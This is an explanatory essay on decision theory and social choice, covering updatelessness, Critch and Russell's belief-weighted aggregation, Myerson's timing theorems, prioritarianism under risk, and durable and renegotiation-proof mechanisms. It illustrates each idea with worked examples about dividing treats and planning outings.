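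### Betting on whose prediction comes true

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examines how an agent should act on behalf of people with different beliefs. In its example, two people are about to receive a cake, and a robot will divide it for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the color.

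The robot could give each person half the cake, for a utility of 20 each. Or it could give the whole cake to the first person if the cake is red and to the second if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

A robot that gives each person's utility a fixed weight and maximizes the weighted sum after seeing the cake can't carry out a plan to give the whole cake to one person or the other depending on its color. It would give the whole cake to the first person only if that person's weight was at least two thirds, and to the second only if the first person's weight was at most one third. Seeing the color doesn't change the weights, so the robot can't do both.

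A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one party's expected utility without lowering another's. Critch and Russell show that this holds exactly when the policy maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. After an observation o, person i's utility therefore counts in proportion to wᵢPᵢ(o), the original weight times the probability that person i had given to o. If the original weights are equal and the cake is red, the first person's utility counts nine times as much as the second's. The main theorem extends this to a series of decisions, with weight shifting toward the party whose beliefs better predicted the agent's observations. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

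Disagreement about probabilities could also send Alice and Bob to Atlanta. Suppose they maximize the equally weighted sum of their expected utilities, Bob is 95 percent sure of getting the job, and Alice thinks the chance is even. If he doesn't get it, her utility counts ten times as much as his, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and he gave it 0.05. Atlanta then has a much higher weighted total, although Boston has the higher unweighted total. Bob would have agreed to this in advance because he hardly expected to need a fallback.

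Garrabrant's geometric couple gives Alice more weight because the branch that didn't occur favored Bob, even if they agree on the odds. The robot instead gives more weight to whoever predicted better, and it satisfies independence. Critch and Russell prove that it behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximizer that is unsure whose picture of the world is correct.

The gains that each person expects from such a bet may also be illusory. A whole cake gives a total utility of 30, compared with 40 from two halves. If the chance of red is really one half, each person's expected utility from the bet is only 15, and both would have been better off sharing. Critch and Russell assume that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Without that assumption, the two should compare evidence before betting. Roger Myerson's theorems instead cover bargainers who withhold private information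 from each other.

### Which prior fixes the policy?

Even if Alice and Bob agree to be updateless, the policy depends on when they start. If they start after the job falls through, they go to Boston. If they start a week earlier, they go to Atlanta. They could also start before either had tastes, when each was equally likely to end up with Alice's or Bob's. Each person's expected utility is then the average of the two utilities, so the product of their expected utilities is highest where the total is highest. "California, else Boston" has a total of 1.12 and "California, else Atlanta" has 1.10, so they again go to Boston if the job falls through. Machina's rule has the same problem with its starting time. An updateless agent that always goes back to the earliest prior may lose the concern for fairness that updatelessness was supposed to protect.

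An early prior can also make an agent ignore what it later learns about its goals. *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a machine built to fill the universe with whatever people value, which is equally likely to be rainbows or puppies. Succeeding is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. The machine will soon observe which they value. If people's values concern only the world they live in, the best policy is to follow the observation, for an expected 95. But their values might also cover the world in which people turn out to value the other thing. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 with probability one half, for an expected 100, while following the observation is still worth 95. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

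To remedy this, *Geometric UDT* treats the two hypotheses as parties in a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. In this example, no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the machine makes whichever thing people turn out to want. Despite the method's name, the machine doesn't violate independence, because its policy maximizes expected utility with a "fair" prior in place of its "honest" one.

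A critic in the discussion thinks rainbows are the right answer, because if people really care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which one they are in. The reply is that people have definite values that the machine doesn't know, and it should not risk ignoring those values completely. The proposal also has a technical weakness when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero and the machine has no reason to leave the fallback, however large the gains under the other hypotheses.

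Soto makes a more general case against relying on updatelessness. He is responding to the hope that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict by adopting it. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which each player can be aggressive or give way, and the worst result is for both to be aggressive. A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a collision, but an opponent who knows this will be aggressive and win. It can therefore look better to commit to aggression before learning anything. If both players start out confident that the other will give way, committing to aggression is the best policy by each player's own prior, so both commit and they collide.

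Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these theories, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the earlier self, knowing very little, must still decide which future information should affect its actions. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. Another reader proposed updating on the results of calculations but not on observations, so that an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubts that every agent would accept that limit if some could gain by ignoring it.

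This is a serious problem for rivals who choose their policies separately. It doesn't affect the mother, who knows the odds of her coin and has no opponent. Alice and Bob avoid it because they choose one policy together. If each hurried to buy a house before hearing what the other wanted, they could end up with houses in both Atlanta and Boston.

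## Deciding before or after the uncertainty is resolved

Alice and Bob's fallback depends on whether they choose it before or after the job falls through. Any group facing a common risk can decide early or late, and under many rules the timing changes what its members get. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) worked out which rules avoid this and which at least ensure that nobody loses by deciding early.

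### Myerson's two theorems

In Myerson's setting, a problem is a set S of feasible allocations, each of which lists a utility for every person. S is convex, so any mixture of two feasible allocations is feasible. It is also comprehensive, so lowering anyone's utility in a feasible allocation gives another feasible allocation. A rule F picks one allocation, F(S), from each S.

Suppose a society will face problem S with probability λ and problem T otherwise. If it waits to find out, its members' expected utilities are λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T). If it decides now, it can plan for both cases. The expected utilities within its reach then form the mixed set λS + (1 − λ)T, and it picks F(λS + (1 − λ)T). The theorems use four conditions:

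- Linearity: deciding early and waiting always give everyone the same expected utility.
- Concavity: deciding early always gives everyone at least as much as waiting.
- Pareto optimality: no feasible allocation is better for everyone than the chosen one.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the allocations that F passed over become unavailable, F's choice stays the same.

Only utilitarian rules, which maximize a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem, satisfy both linearity and Pareto optimality. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives. An egalitarian rule starts from a fixed point and raises everyone's utility in fixed proportions as far as the feasible set allows.

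The first theorem has a short proof:

1. For each problem S and each feasible allocation x, write down the difference x − F(S), which shows what everyone would gain or lose if society picked x instead.
2. By linearity, a mixture of two such differences is also such a difference, in the mixed problem. The set of all differences is therefore convex.
3. By Pareto optimality, no difference is positive for everyone. A plane then separates the differences from the allocations that are positive for everyone, which gives a set of non-negative weights under which no difference has a positive weighted sum. So F(S) has the highest weighted sum in every problem.

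For the second theorem, suppose F chooses x in some problem. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it still chooses x when the only other options give nobody more than x does. Mix two of these reduced problems, with choices x and y. No option in the mixed problem gives anyone more than the mixture of x and y, and concavity guarantees everyone at least that much, so F chooses that mixture. The allocations that F ever chooses therefore form a convex set. If they all lie on one line, it must slope upward for everyone, since F has to choose something even when every option is terrible. By Pareto optimality, F must then choose the highest feasible point on the line, so F is egalitarian. The harder part of the proof shows that F must be utilitarian if the chosen allocations don't all lie on one line.

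### A dry or a wet afternoon

Suppose Abby and Ben's mother has to plan an afternoon that is equally likely to be dry or wet. If it is dry, Abby can have 2 units of utility and Ben 1 without conflict, written (2, 1) with Abby's number first. If it is wet, they must divide 2 units between them.

| Rule | Wet division if she waits | Expected utilities | Wet division if she plans ahead | Expected utilities |
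|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Egalitarian | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | Any | Total of 2.5 | Any | Total of 2.5 |

If the mother ranks by the Nash product and plans ahead, she makes up for Abby's better dry afternoon by favoring Ben if it is wet. This raises the product of their expected utilities from 1.5 to about 1.56. But once it rains, the planned division has a product of 0.75 and an even split has a product of 1, so she no longer wants to carry out the plan. Abby also expects less under the early plan than if her mother had waited, so the Nash product violates concavity.

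The egalitarian mother who waits gives each child 1 unit even on a dry day, because her rule places no value on a second unit for Abby. If she plans ahead, she lets Abby keep that unit on a dry day and gives Ben a larger share on a wet day in exchange, and both children gain 0.25. But concavity doesn't make this plan stable, because when it rains, she too would rather split the units evenly.

The utilitarian total is the same either way, but a utilitarian still has to break ties consistently. If she always picks the tied allocation that makes the children most equal, she plans (0.5, 1.5) and then prefers (1, 1) in the rain. If she always takes the midpoint of the tied allocations, she chooses (1, 1) both times. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) prove that, for two people, the rules that satisfy linearity and Pareto optimality are exactly the utilitarian ones with what they call "egalitarian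 tie-breaking".

Fixed utilitarian weights require a common scale for different people's utilities, which bargaining theory usually does not use. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* replaces one of Nash's axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a weak form of linearity and obtains the relative utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of people's proportional gains. Peitler derives the same rule from standard axioms and the requirement that randomizing make a group neither better nor worse off. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds that any bargaining rule that imposes ex ante symmetry conflicts with the axioms of expected utility.

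Even the relative utilitarian rule depends on timing if the mother recalculates the proportions after learning the weather. Before she knows it, Abby can expect at most 2 and Ben at most 1.5, so a unit for Ben counts a third more, and under the rule she plans to give him both units if it rains. Once it is raining, each child could get at most 2, so their units count equally and all divisions are equally good.

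### Equal prospects or equal results

Ex ante egalitarians care how equal people's expected utilities are, while ex post egalitarians care how equal their final utilities are. Suppose the mother can give a treat to Abby, toss a coin to decide which child gets it, or toss a coin that brings both children a treat on heads and neither on tails. An ex ante egalitarian ranks the two tosses equally, above the gift to Abby, because each toss gives both children an even chance of a treat. An ex post egalitarian ranks the gift and the first toss equally, because one child always goes without, and ranks the shared toss highest, because the children always end up equal. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace this debate over how egalitarianism applies to risk back to Diamond's objection to Harsanyi.

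Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. They value a final outcome by Σᵢ f(vᵢ), where vᵢ is person i's well-being and f is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so each extra unit of well-being adds less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a case from Thomas Nagel in which a parent chooses where to live. A healthy child and a sick child would have well-being of 20 and 10 in the city, or 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian picks the suburb. A prioritarian picks the city if f is concave enough, which is true of −1/v but not of √v.

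When results are uncertain, prioritarians can apply f at two different points. With p(s) for the probability of state s, the two versions are:

- Ex post: Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ f(vᵢ(s)), which transforms each person's final well-being and then averages.
- Ex ante: Σᵢ f(Σₛ p(s)vᵢ(s)), which averages each person's well-being first and then transforms it.

The mother's geometric rule is ex ante prioritarianism with the logarithm as f, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Like her preferences, ex ante prioritarianism violates independence. Ex post prioritarianism satisfies independence but violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that society should not choose an option if another gives everyone a higher expectation.

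Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that this violation can occur with only one person. Let f be the square root, and suppose Abby can have either 100 for certain or an even chance of 140 or 64. The gamble gives her an expectation of 102, but an ex post prioritarian scores the gamble at 9.92 and the certain 100 at 10, and so refuses the gamble on her behalf. *Assessing risky social situations* calls this paternalism and questions whether a concern about inequality can justify it where there is no inequality.

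Toby Ord found a case that looks worse. The same ex post prioritarian would rather leave one person at 36 and another at 49 than take a gamble that is equally likely to leave both at 4 or both at 100. The gamble would give each person an expectation of 52 and keep them equal whatever happened.

An ex post egalitarian can avoid Ord's case by replacing each result with the equal level of well-being that would be just as good, then averaging those levels. The unequal result is then worth 42.25 and the gamble 52. But this method violates ex ante Pareto in other cases. It assigns a coin toss for one treat a value of 0.25, and so ranks the toss below giving each child 0.3 for certain, although each child expects 0.5 from the toss. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011) shows that, under certain richness assumptions, only utilitarian rules belong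 both to this family and to the generalized utilitarian family, whose members transform expected utilities before adding them.

### Hammond's case for judging results

Peter Hammond argued in 1983 that ex post welfare is the dynamically consistent objective for a society. A society that assigns a value to every final result and ranks plans by their average value maximizes expected utility. It can ignore branches that did not occur, and the plan it judged best at the start remains the best way to continue. On a wet afternoon, for instance, an ex post prioritarian mother splits the 2 units evenly, as she always intended. An ex ante egalitarian who considers only what can still happen faces Ben's demand for another toss after every result.

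This kind of consistency gives the coin toss no value of its own, since tossing for the treat is worth no more than giving it outright. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a variant that Hammond and Broome proposed, which keeps utilitarianism as the formal criterion but changes how it measures utility. The variant can restore the toss's value in the same way as redescribing the outcomes, but it has the same problems.

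Hammond's argument is sound for societies that may not look back. But Machina's rule also gives consistency, so the argument gives anyone who follows that rule no reason to adopt ex post welfare. Hammond strengthened the result in 1996 for those who look only ahead. A social choice rule that is dynamically consistent and forward-looking and respects the Pareto principle must add up individual utilities. An ex post egalitarian therefore has to reject ex ante Pareto. Even utilitarians face a problem when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that society can respect unanimous ex ante preferences and also satisfy the ex post criterion if everyone uses the same probabilities, but not in general if the probabilities differ.

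### A sequence that leaves everyone with less

Gustafsson shows that ex ante prioritarians can lower everyone's expectation through a sequence of choices. They seem to have an advantage here only because they never do so in a single choice. The following numbers fit his example, with the square root as f. A planner receives an offer affecting two children, Abby and Ben, after a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, she can leave both children at 100 or raise Abby to 140 while lowering Ben to 64. If it lands tails, the offer is the same with the children reversed.

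| Plan | Abby's expectation | Ben's expectation | Score before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Accept only after heads | 120 | 82 | 20.01 |
| Accept only after tails | 82 | 120 | 20.01 |
| Accept both offers | 102 | 102 | 20.20 |

After the toss, refusing scores 10 + 10 = 20 and accepting scores 11.83 + 8 = 19.83, so the planner refuses whichever way the coin landed. Each child's expectation at the start is therefore 100, when it could have been 102. The planner chooses the same way whether she is naive or sophisticated, because each choice is the last one and involves no uncertainty. Gustafsson proves that a case like this exists for every strictly concave f.

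One could object that accepting both offers was never a real option, since the planner knew she would refuse. Gustafsson replies that she would refuse only because of the rule he is assessing, so one can't defend the rule by citing her refusal.

A resolute planner ranks the four plans from the standpoint she had before the toss, accepts both offers, and avoids the loss. Gustafsson thinks this solution is too demanding because it requires a privileged starting point, and any particular one looks arbitrary. If the starting point is each agent's first choice, the loss returns when one person decides after heads and another after tails, each for the first time. If it is the beginning of time, the planner needs expectations for people who might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had any.

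He also objects that after heads the planner takes 36 from Ben, who ends up worse off, to give Abby 40. The two amounts could be almost equal. The planner knows how the coin landed when she denies priority to the worse-off child, which conflicts with the idea that made her a prioritarian.

This second objection is stronger against a prioritarian than against the mother with one treat. The mother wanted each child to have a fair chance, and Ben had one. But prioritarians care about how badly off Ben is, and having had a chance of 140 doesn't make 64 any better for him.

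When Gustafsson faults the planner who refuses, he appeals to people's expectations before the toss, when they are still current and it is already clear that her theory will lower them for everyone. This is his answer to the worry that he too relies on past expectations. He concludes that ex ante prioritarians have no advantage over ex post ones in this respect.

### Hayashi's updating rule

Hayashi (2015) argues in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* that a society should take the past into account even if individuals need not. In his adaptation of Aesop's fable, an ant and a grasshopper each start the summer with 2 units of food. The ant eats 1 and stores 1, and the grasshopper eats both. If society considers only the winter and wants equality, it splits the stored unit, which gives the grasshopper 2.5 units over the two seasons and the ant 1.5. To justify leaving the whole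 unit to the ant, society has to consider the summer too.

Hayashi does not think appealing to the original plan is enough, and parodies that answer: "Grasshopper, you should die. Why? Because we decided that before." Dynamic consistency alone also doesn't rule out absurd preferences. A person who wants a double helping of cake on the first day and equal helpings on every later day can follow that plan consistently, but it is odd that only the first day is ever special. Hayashi therefore looks for axioms that are recurrent, meaning that if society's initial ranking satisfies them, so does every ranking derived from it by consistent updating.

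Anonymity treats people as interchangeable, and homogeneity means that multiplying all utilities by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Neither property is recurrent. The Nash product satisfies both before the toss but loses both afterwards, when each child has a different credit for the lost branch. Hayashi still allows a society to impose anonymity at the start if it agrees that the start is special.

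His recurrent axioms include Pareto, continuity, aversion to inequality, and separability between people, which means that those whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it. He also requires that adding the same amount to everyone's utility leave the ranking unchanged. With at least three people, the axioms leave only weighted utilitarian sums and the exponential form

W = −Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−λUᵢ),

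where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility, aᵢ is that person's weight, and λ > 0 measures aversion to inequality. Suppose society learns that event E has occurred. Let Lᵢ be the amount that the lost branches contributed to person i's expected utility at the start. Then Uᵢ equals Lᵢ plus p(E) times what the person can expect now, and the exponential splits into two factors. Society therefore multiplies each aᵢ by exp(−λLᵢ), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and replaces λ with λp(E).

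The mother can use this formula if the group includes a third person whom the treat does not affect. The scores here leave that person out, and a child's utility is 1 with the treat and 0 without it. If the children's weights are equal and λ is about 1.39, a toss scores −0.5, which is higher than the −0.625 for an outright gift. After heads, Ben has lost a 50% chance of the treat, so his weight falls to one third and Abby's rises to two thirds, while λ halves. Giving the treat to Abby now scores highest, at −0.667, compared with −0.707 for tossing again and −0.833 for giving it to Ben. Hayashi offers this kind of updating as an explanation of "You had your chance!"

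However, recurrence preserves only the form of the ranking. Each time society learns something, λ shrinks in proportion to the probability of what it has learned, so a society that began this process long ago is almost utilitarian, with unequal weights. If society must ignore what did not happen, only the weighted utilitarian sum is possible, as in Myerson's first theorem.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hayashi (2011) also lets people disagree about probabilities. The utilitarian sum then multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the event, as Critch and Russell's robot does. The exponential form needs a separate λ for each person, and each λ shrinks according to that person's beliefs.

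Differences in patience cause a similar problem. Hayashi cites results by Stéphane Zuber and by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv on societies that respect the Pareto principle, stay dynamically consistent, and ignore both history and the date. Such a society must add up individual utilities, and is possible only if everyone discounts the future at the same rate.

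## Collective rules that survive renegotiation

So far the mother has known how much the treat is worth to each child. Usually only the child knows that, and she has to rely on what the children tell her. This adds an interim stage between ex ante and ex post, when each person knows their own private information but nobody else's. At this stage, people may object to a rule that everyone welcomed ex ante, and an objection can reveal what the objector knows.

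### Two children who know their own minds

Suppose the treat is worth either 4 or 1 to each child, independently and with equal probability, and going without is worth 0. The mother could toss a coin, or she could give the treat to the keener child and toss a coin only if they are equally keen.

| Rule | Child's expected utility beforehand | After learning the value is 4 | After learning the value is 1 |
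|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Keener child gets it | 1.625 | 3 | 0.25 |

Under the keener-child rule, a child with a value of 4 gets the treat three times in four, and a child with a value of 1 gets it one time in four. Before learning their values, both children prefer this rule to a coin toss, but a child who learns that their value is 1 would then prefer the toss.

That child would also gain by exaggerating. Claiming a value of 4 raises the chance of the treat to three quarters, which is worth 0.75. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if telling the truth is best for each person when everyone else does so. The keener-child rule fails this test, but the toss passes because its outcome doesn't depend on what the children say.

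If the mother has only the treat to work with, no incentive-compatible rule is better for both children than the toss. A child wants the treat whether it is worth 4 or 1, so they make whichever claim gives them the better chance of getting it, and tell the truth only if both claims give the same chance. Each child's expected utility is then 2.5 times that chance, and the two children's chances can't add up to more than 1. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) prove a related result for groups choosing between two alternatives. If the members' utilities are independent, majority voting is best ex ante among the incentive-compatible rules that treat everyone alike.

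But suppose that a child who claims a value of 4 has to pay the other child pocket money worth 1. A child with a value of 1 now expects 0.25 from the treat and 0.5 from the other's payments, for a total of 0.75. Exaggerating would reduce that total to 0.25. A child with a value of 4 expects 2.5. Both children expect more than they would from the toss, so they would agree to replace it even after learning their own values.

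### Six kinds of efficiency

Whether a rule counts as efficient depends on when we ask and on which other rules we compare it with. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts. An efficient rule is one that no other available rule dominates, and there are three kinds of dominance:

- Ex ante: the other rule gives everyone at least as much expected utility before anyone has learned anything, and gives someone more.
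- Interim: it gives everyone at least as much whatever they may have learned about themselves, and gives someone more in some case.
- Ex post: it gives everyone at least as much for every combination of private information, and gives someone more for some combination.

Each kind has two versions. Classical efficiency compares a rule with everything physically possible, while incentive efficiency compares an incentive-compatible rule only with other incentive-compatible rules.

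A rule that does better for every combination of private information also does better on average whatever a person learns, and so also before anyone learns anything. Ex post dominance therefore implies interim dominance, which implies ex ante dominance. The order reverses for efficiency, so every ex ante efficient rule is interim efficient, and every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient. This holds in both versions.

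The sets differ in size, as the children's example shows. If the mother can see how keen the children are, the keener-child rule dominates the toss ex ante, so the toss isn't classically efficient at that stage. The toss is classically efficient at the interim stage, though, because any rule that gives a keen child a better chance gives a worse chance to some child in another position.

An incentive-compatible rule that is classically efficient at some stage is also incentive efficient at that stage, because incentive efficiency compares it only with other incentive-compatible rules. The converse does not hold. Without pocket money, for example, the toss is incentive efficient ex ante, even though everyone would do better if the children could be trusted to tell the truth.

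### Voting on a change

Suppose the mother can read the children's faces, so the keener-child rule is workable, but each child knows only their own value. An outsider asks whether they would rather toss a coin, and the rule changes only if both say yes. A child with a value of 1 is tempted to agree, because the toss is worth 0.5 to them and the existing rule only 0.25. But a yes matters only if the other child also says yes, and a child with a value of 4 would not. If both values are 1, the existing rule already calls for a toss, so a child who objects to the rule gains nothing from the vote. Both children could have predicted this objection, and the figure of 1.625 already takes it into account.

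Holmstrom and Myerson turn votes like this into a test. The group has an incentive-compatible standing rule, and a neutral party proposes an alternative, which may be any procedure in which people send messages and an outcome follows. Everyone votes at the same time, and each person also decides which message to send if the alternative wins. The group adopts the alternative only if the vote is unanimous. Otherwise it applies the standing rule to everyone's honest reports. An equilibrium has to satisfy three conditions:

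1. Each person votes for whichever option is better for them, given what they know and what they would learn from everyone else's voting yes.
2. Each person's message in the alternative is best for them, given the other people's messages and the same inference.
3. These inferences fit the way people of each type vote.

A rule is durable if, for every alternative, the voting game has an equilibrium in which somebody always votes no, whatever private information people have. Each person's vote must be their best choice if everyone else votes yes, even when nobody expects a unanimous yes. Without this condition, every rule would be durable, because people could all vote no simply because they expected the others to.

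Durability is fairly lenient, since one equilibrium that preserves the rule is enough. Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, define a stricter property, resilience, which requires that no coalition have any equilibrium in which it might abandon the rule. They also show that a vote for change is credible only if those who vote yes expect to gain, taking into account what the others' yes votes imply about their private information. Everyone else must do no better by voting yes, and those who adopt the alternative must have no reason to lie under it.

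Their example is a sale in which only the seller knows whether an item is any good. For instance, a good item might be worth 6 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one nothing to either, with the two equally likely. If the item is good, a sale at a price of 8 benefits both. But a seller with a bad item would also vote for the sale, so the buyer learns nothing from the seller's vote. The buyer therefore values the item at 5 on average and votes against the sale.

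### A good rule that comes apart

Holmstrom and Myerson show that a group may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. This can happen when a family plans an outing. Abby is either tired or lively, and Ben is either well or ill. All four combinations are equally likely, and each child knows only their own condition.

| | Film at home | Park | Funfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abby, if tired | 2 | 1 | 0 |
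| Abby, if lively | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben, if well | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, if ill | 2 | 1 | −8 |

The mother asks the children how they are and applies this rule:

| | Ben says he is well | Ben says he is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Abby says she is tired | Film | Park |
| Abby says she is lively | Funfair | Park |

The top right entry removes Ben's incentive to lie about being ill, even though a tired Abby and an ill Ben would both prefer the film. If he is well and says so, he gets the film or the funfair, for an average utility of 1, and he would also get 1 by claiming to be ill. If claiming to be ill got him the film whenever Abby was tired, he would claim it every time. The rule produces a total expected utility of 5, the highest that any incentive-compatible rule can reach.

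If someone now proposes watching the film whatever the children say, a tired Abby votes yes, because she expects only 1.5 from the rule. Ben votes yes too, since nothing is better for him than the film. So whenever Abby is tired, the children unanimously drop a rule that was efficient when they adopted it. No equilibrium prevents this, because an ill Ben always gains from the change and a tired Abby gains whenever Ben is ill.

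The rule also fails when nobody proposes anything. If Abby could have suggested the film and didn't, Ben can tell that she is lively. They would then go to the funfair if he admitted to being well, so he says he is ill even when he isn't, and they go to the park. A lively Abby gets 4 instead of the 6.5 she expected. The mother's rule worked only while Ben was unsure about Abby, and either a proposal or silence removes his doubt. Once the children foresee this, they watch the film if Abby is tired and go to the park if she is lively, and the total falls to 4.5.

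This can't happen if only one person has private information. Suppose that person is Abby, and consider a combined rule that uses the alternative when she would vote for it and the standing rule otherwise. She has no reason to misreport under this rule, since it gives her whichever option she prefers. The others accept the alternative only if it is good enough for them, given what her yes vote reveals. If the vote made anyone better off, the combined rule would therefore dominate the standing rule, so the standing rule could not have been incentive efficient. Every interim incentive-efficient rule is therefore durable in this case. The argument fails for the outing because Ben has a report of his own, which he can change in response to Abby's vote.

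Holmstrom and Myerson also prove that efficient durable rules exist. In the outing example, one such rule has the mother choose the film if Abby is tired and the park if Abby is lively and Ben is ill. If Abby is lively and Ben is well, the mother tosses a coin between the film and the funfair. A tired Abby already gets her favorite, so only a lively Abby could want a change, and if she votes for one, Ben learns that she is lively. He still has no reason to lie, because if he is well, the coin toss is worth 1 to him, the same as the park. Only Ben then has private information, and no incentive-compatible rule improves on this one.

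The extra stability leaves Abby worse off in expectation. Before she knows how she will feel, she expects 3.125 from the durable rule and 4 from the fragile one, while Ben expects 1.5 from the durable rule and 1 from the fragile one. A family that could bind itself in advance might reasonably prefer the fragile rule.

How much a group loses by waiting also depends on how it bargains. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, argues that people who settle on a rule before they learn anything can reach an incentive-efficient result, while those who bargain later may leak information in the process. But Crawford finds at least one way to organize the later bargaining that achieves everything an early commitment could. The leak therefore comes partly from the procedure, and a family may be able to avoid it by carefully choosing who can propose what, and when.

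### What a refusal reveals

In the durability test, a failed vote does no harm because the standing rule still applies as if nobody had voted. Often there is no such rule to fall back on. In *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, Cramton and Palfrey (1990) consider a group whose members must all accept a proposal. If anyone refuses, they compete with each other instead, and seeing who refused changes how they compete.

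Their main example has two firms that could form a cartel. Each firm knows only its own unit cost, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the cartel, the cheaper firm produces everything and the two share the revenue. If refusing to join revealed nothing about a firm's cost, every firm would join. Even the firm with the least to gain, whose cost is about 0.22, would expect a profit of 0.0999 in the cartel, compared with 0.093 outside it.

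But low-cost firms gain least from joining, so a refusal suggests a low cost. The other firm then expects a strong competitor and cuts its output, which makes competing more profitable for the firm that refused. Cramton and Palfrey look for a credible veto set. This is a group of types who would gain by refusing if everyone inferred from the refusal that the firm belonged to that group, while all other types would rather accept. Here the group consists of firms with costs below about 0.444. Some of them strictly gain, so the cartel is not ratifiable.

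Refusing a proposal can also hurt the firm that refuses. Suppose the proposal sets a small minimum output for any firm that produces at all. A high-cost firm that would have produced less than the minimum wants to refuse, but refusing reveals that it is a weak competitor, which makes competing less attractive to it. The proposal is ratifiable, although some firms would reject it if they could do so without revealing that they are weak.

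If the children will scramble for the treat unless both accept a toss, the toss could fail in the same way as the cartel. If Ben refuses it, he may convince Abby that he will scramble hard, and she may give up. Ben objects before the toss, expecting to do better without it. His objection is more dangerous than one from a child who has already lost, because it changes what Abby will do.

### Selling the treat afterwards

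People also learn about each other while a rule is in operation. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (1987) examines when two people who can see each other's messages under a rule have no reason to change their own. Françoise Forges's notion of posterior efficiency requires that people be unable to agree on a better outcome once the original outcome has revealed some of what they know.

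Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, set a stricter requirement, assuming that people can pay each other. They call a rule ex post renegotiation-proof if nobody can propose a change to its outcome that everyone would accept, and if nobody can gain by first misleading the others and then renegotiating. The rule must meet both conditions under every plausible way of renegotiating, because its designer may not know how people will bargain. They illustrate how the second condition can fail with an auction from Garratt and Tröger, in which a bidder who has no use for the object may bid in order to resell it.

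The children's payment rule has the same weakness. Suppose Abby values the treat at 1 but claims 4. If Ben also values it at 1, she gets the treat and pays 1, so she gains nothing. If he values it at 4, their payments cancel out and they toss a coin. When she wins, she can sell him the treat for almost 4. Lying gains her about 1 on average, compared with 0.75 for telling the truth.

A higher payment discourages this, but if it is too high, a keen child does better by claiming a value of 1 and then buying the treat from a sibling who doesn't much want it. If the child who lies can capture all the gains from the later sale, only a payment of 1.25 prevents both tricks. A claim of 4 reduces the other child's expected utility from the treat by the same amount, from 2.25 to 1. Neeman and Pavlov prove more generally that when people's values are private and independent, a rule is renegotiation-proof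 if it is efficient, its payments balance, and each person pays for the expected effect of their report on everyone else.

With a payment of 1.25, a child who values the treat at 1 has an expected payoff of 0.875, and a child who values it at 4 has an expected payoff of 2.375. The mother can produce the same expected payoffs more simply by tossing a coin and letting the winner sell the treat for 2.5. A losing child who complains may then be offering to buy the treat, and both children gain from the sale if the winner values it less.

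Brothers and sisters often know how much the other wants something even when their mother doesn't, which makes her task harder. Neeman and Pavlov show that when two people know each other's values, each must pay for the actual effect of their report on the other, not just the average effect. If each person's value can be either 4 or 1, the payments can't balance in all four cases, so no rule is renegotiation-proof. Neeman and Pavlov suggest that we should not expect to see institutions with stable rules in such settings.

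Adding a third child, Cleo, solves the problem. The mother asks Abby and Ben separately to report both of their values, and if their reports disagree, each pays Cleo a large fine. Abby and Ben would like to cancel the fines afterwards, but Cleo has no reason to agree. With three or more people who all know one another's values, any ex post efficient rule can survive renegotiation this way.

### When the losers have the votes

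Ben's original complaint involves no private information and no offer. Everyone can see that Abby won, and any change that helps him hurts her. If both children must consent to a change, she will refuse and the toss will stand. Both knew beforehand that one of them would lose, so they learn nothing new from his complaint. Whether Ben has a moral complaint is a separate question.

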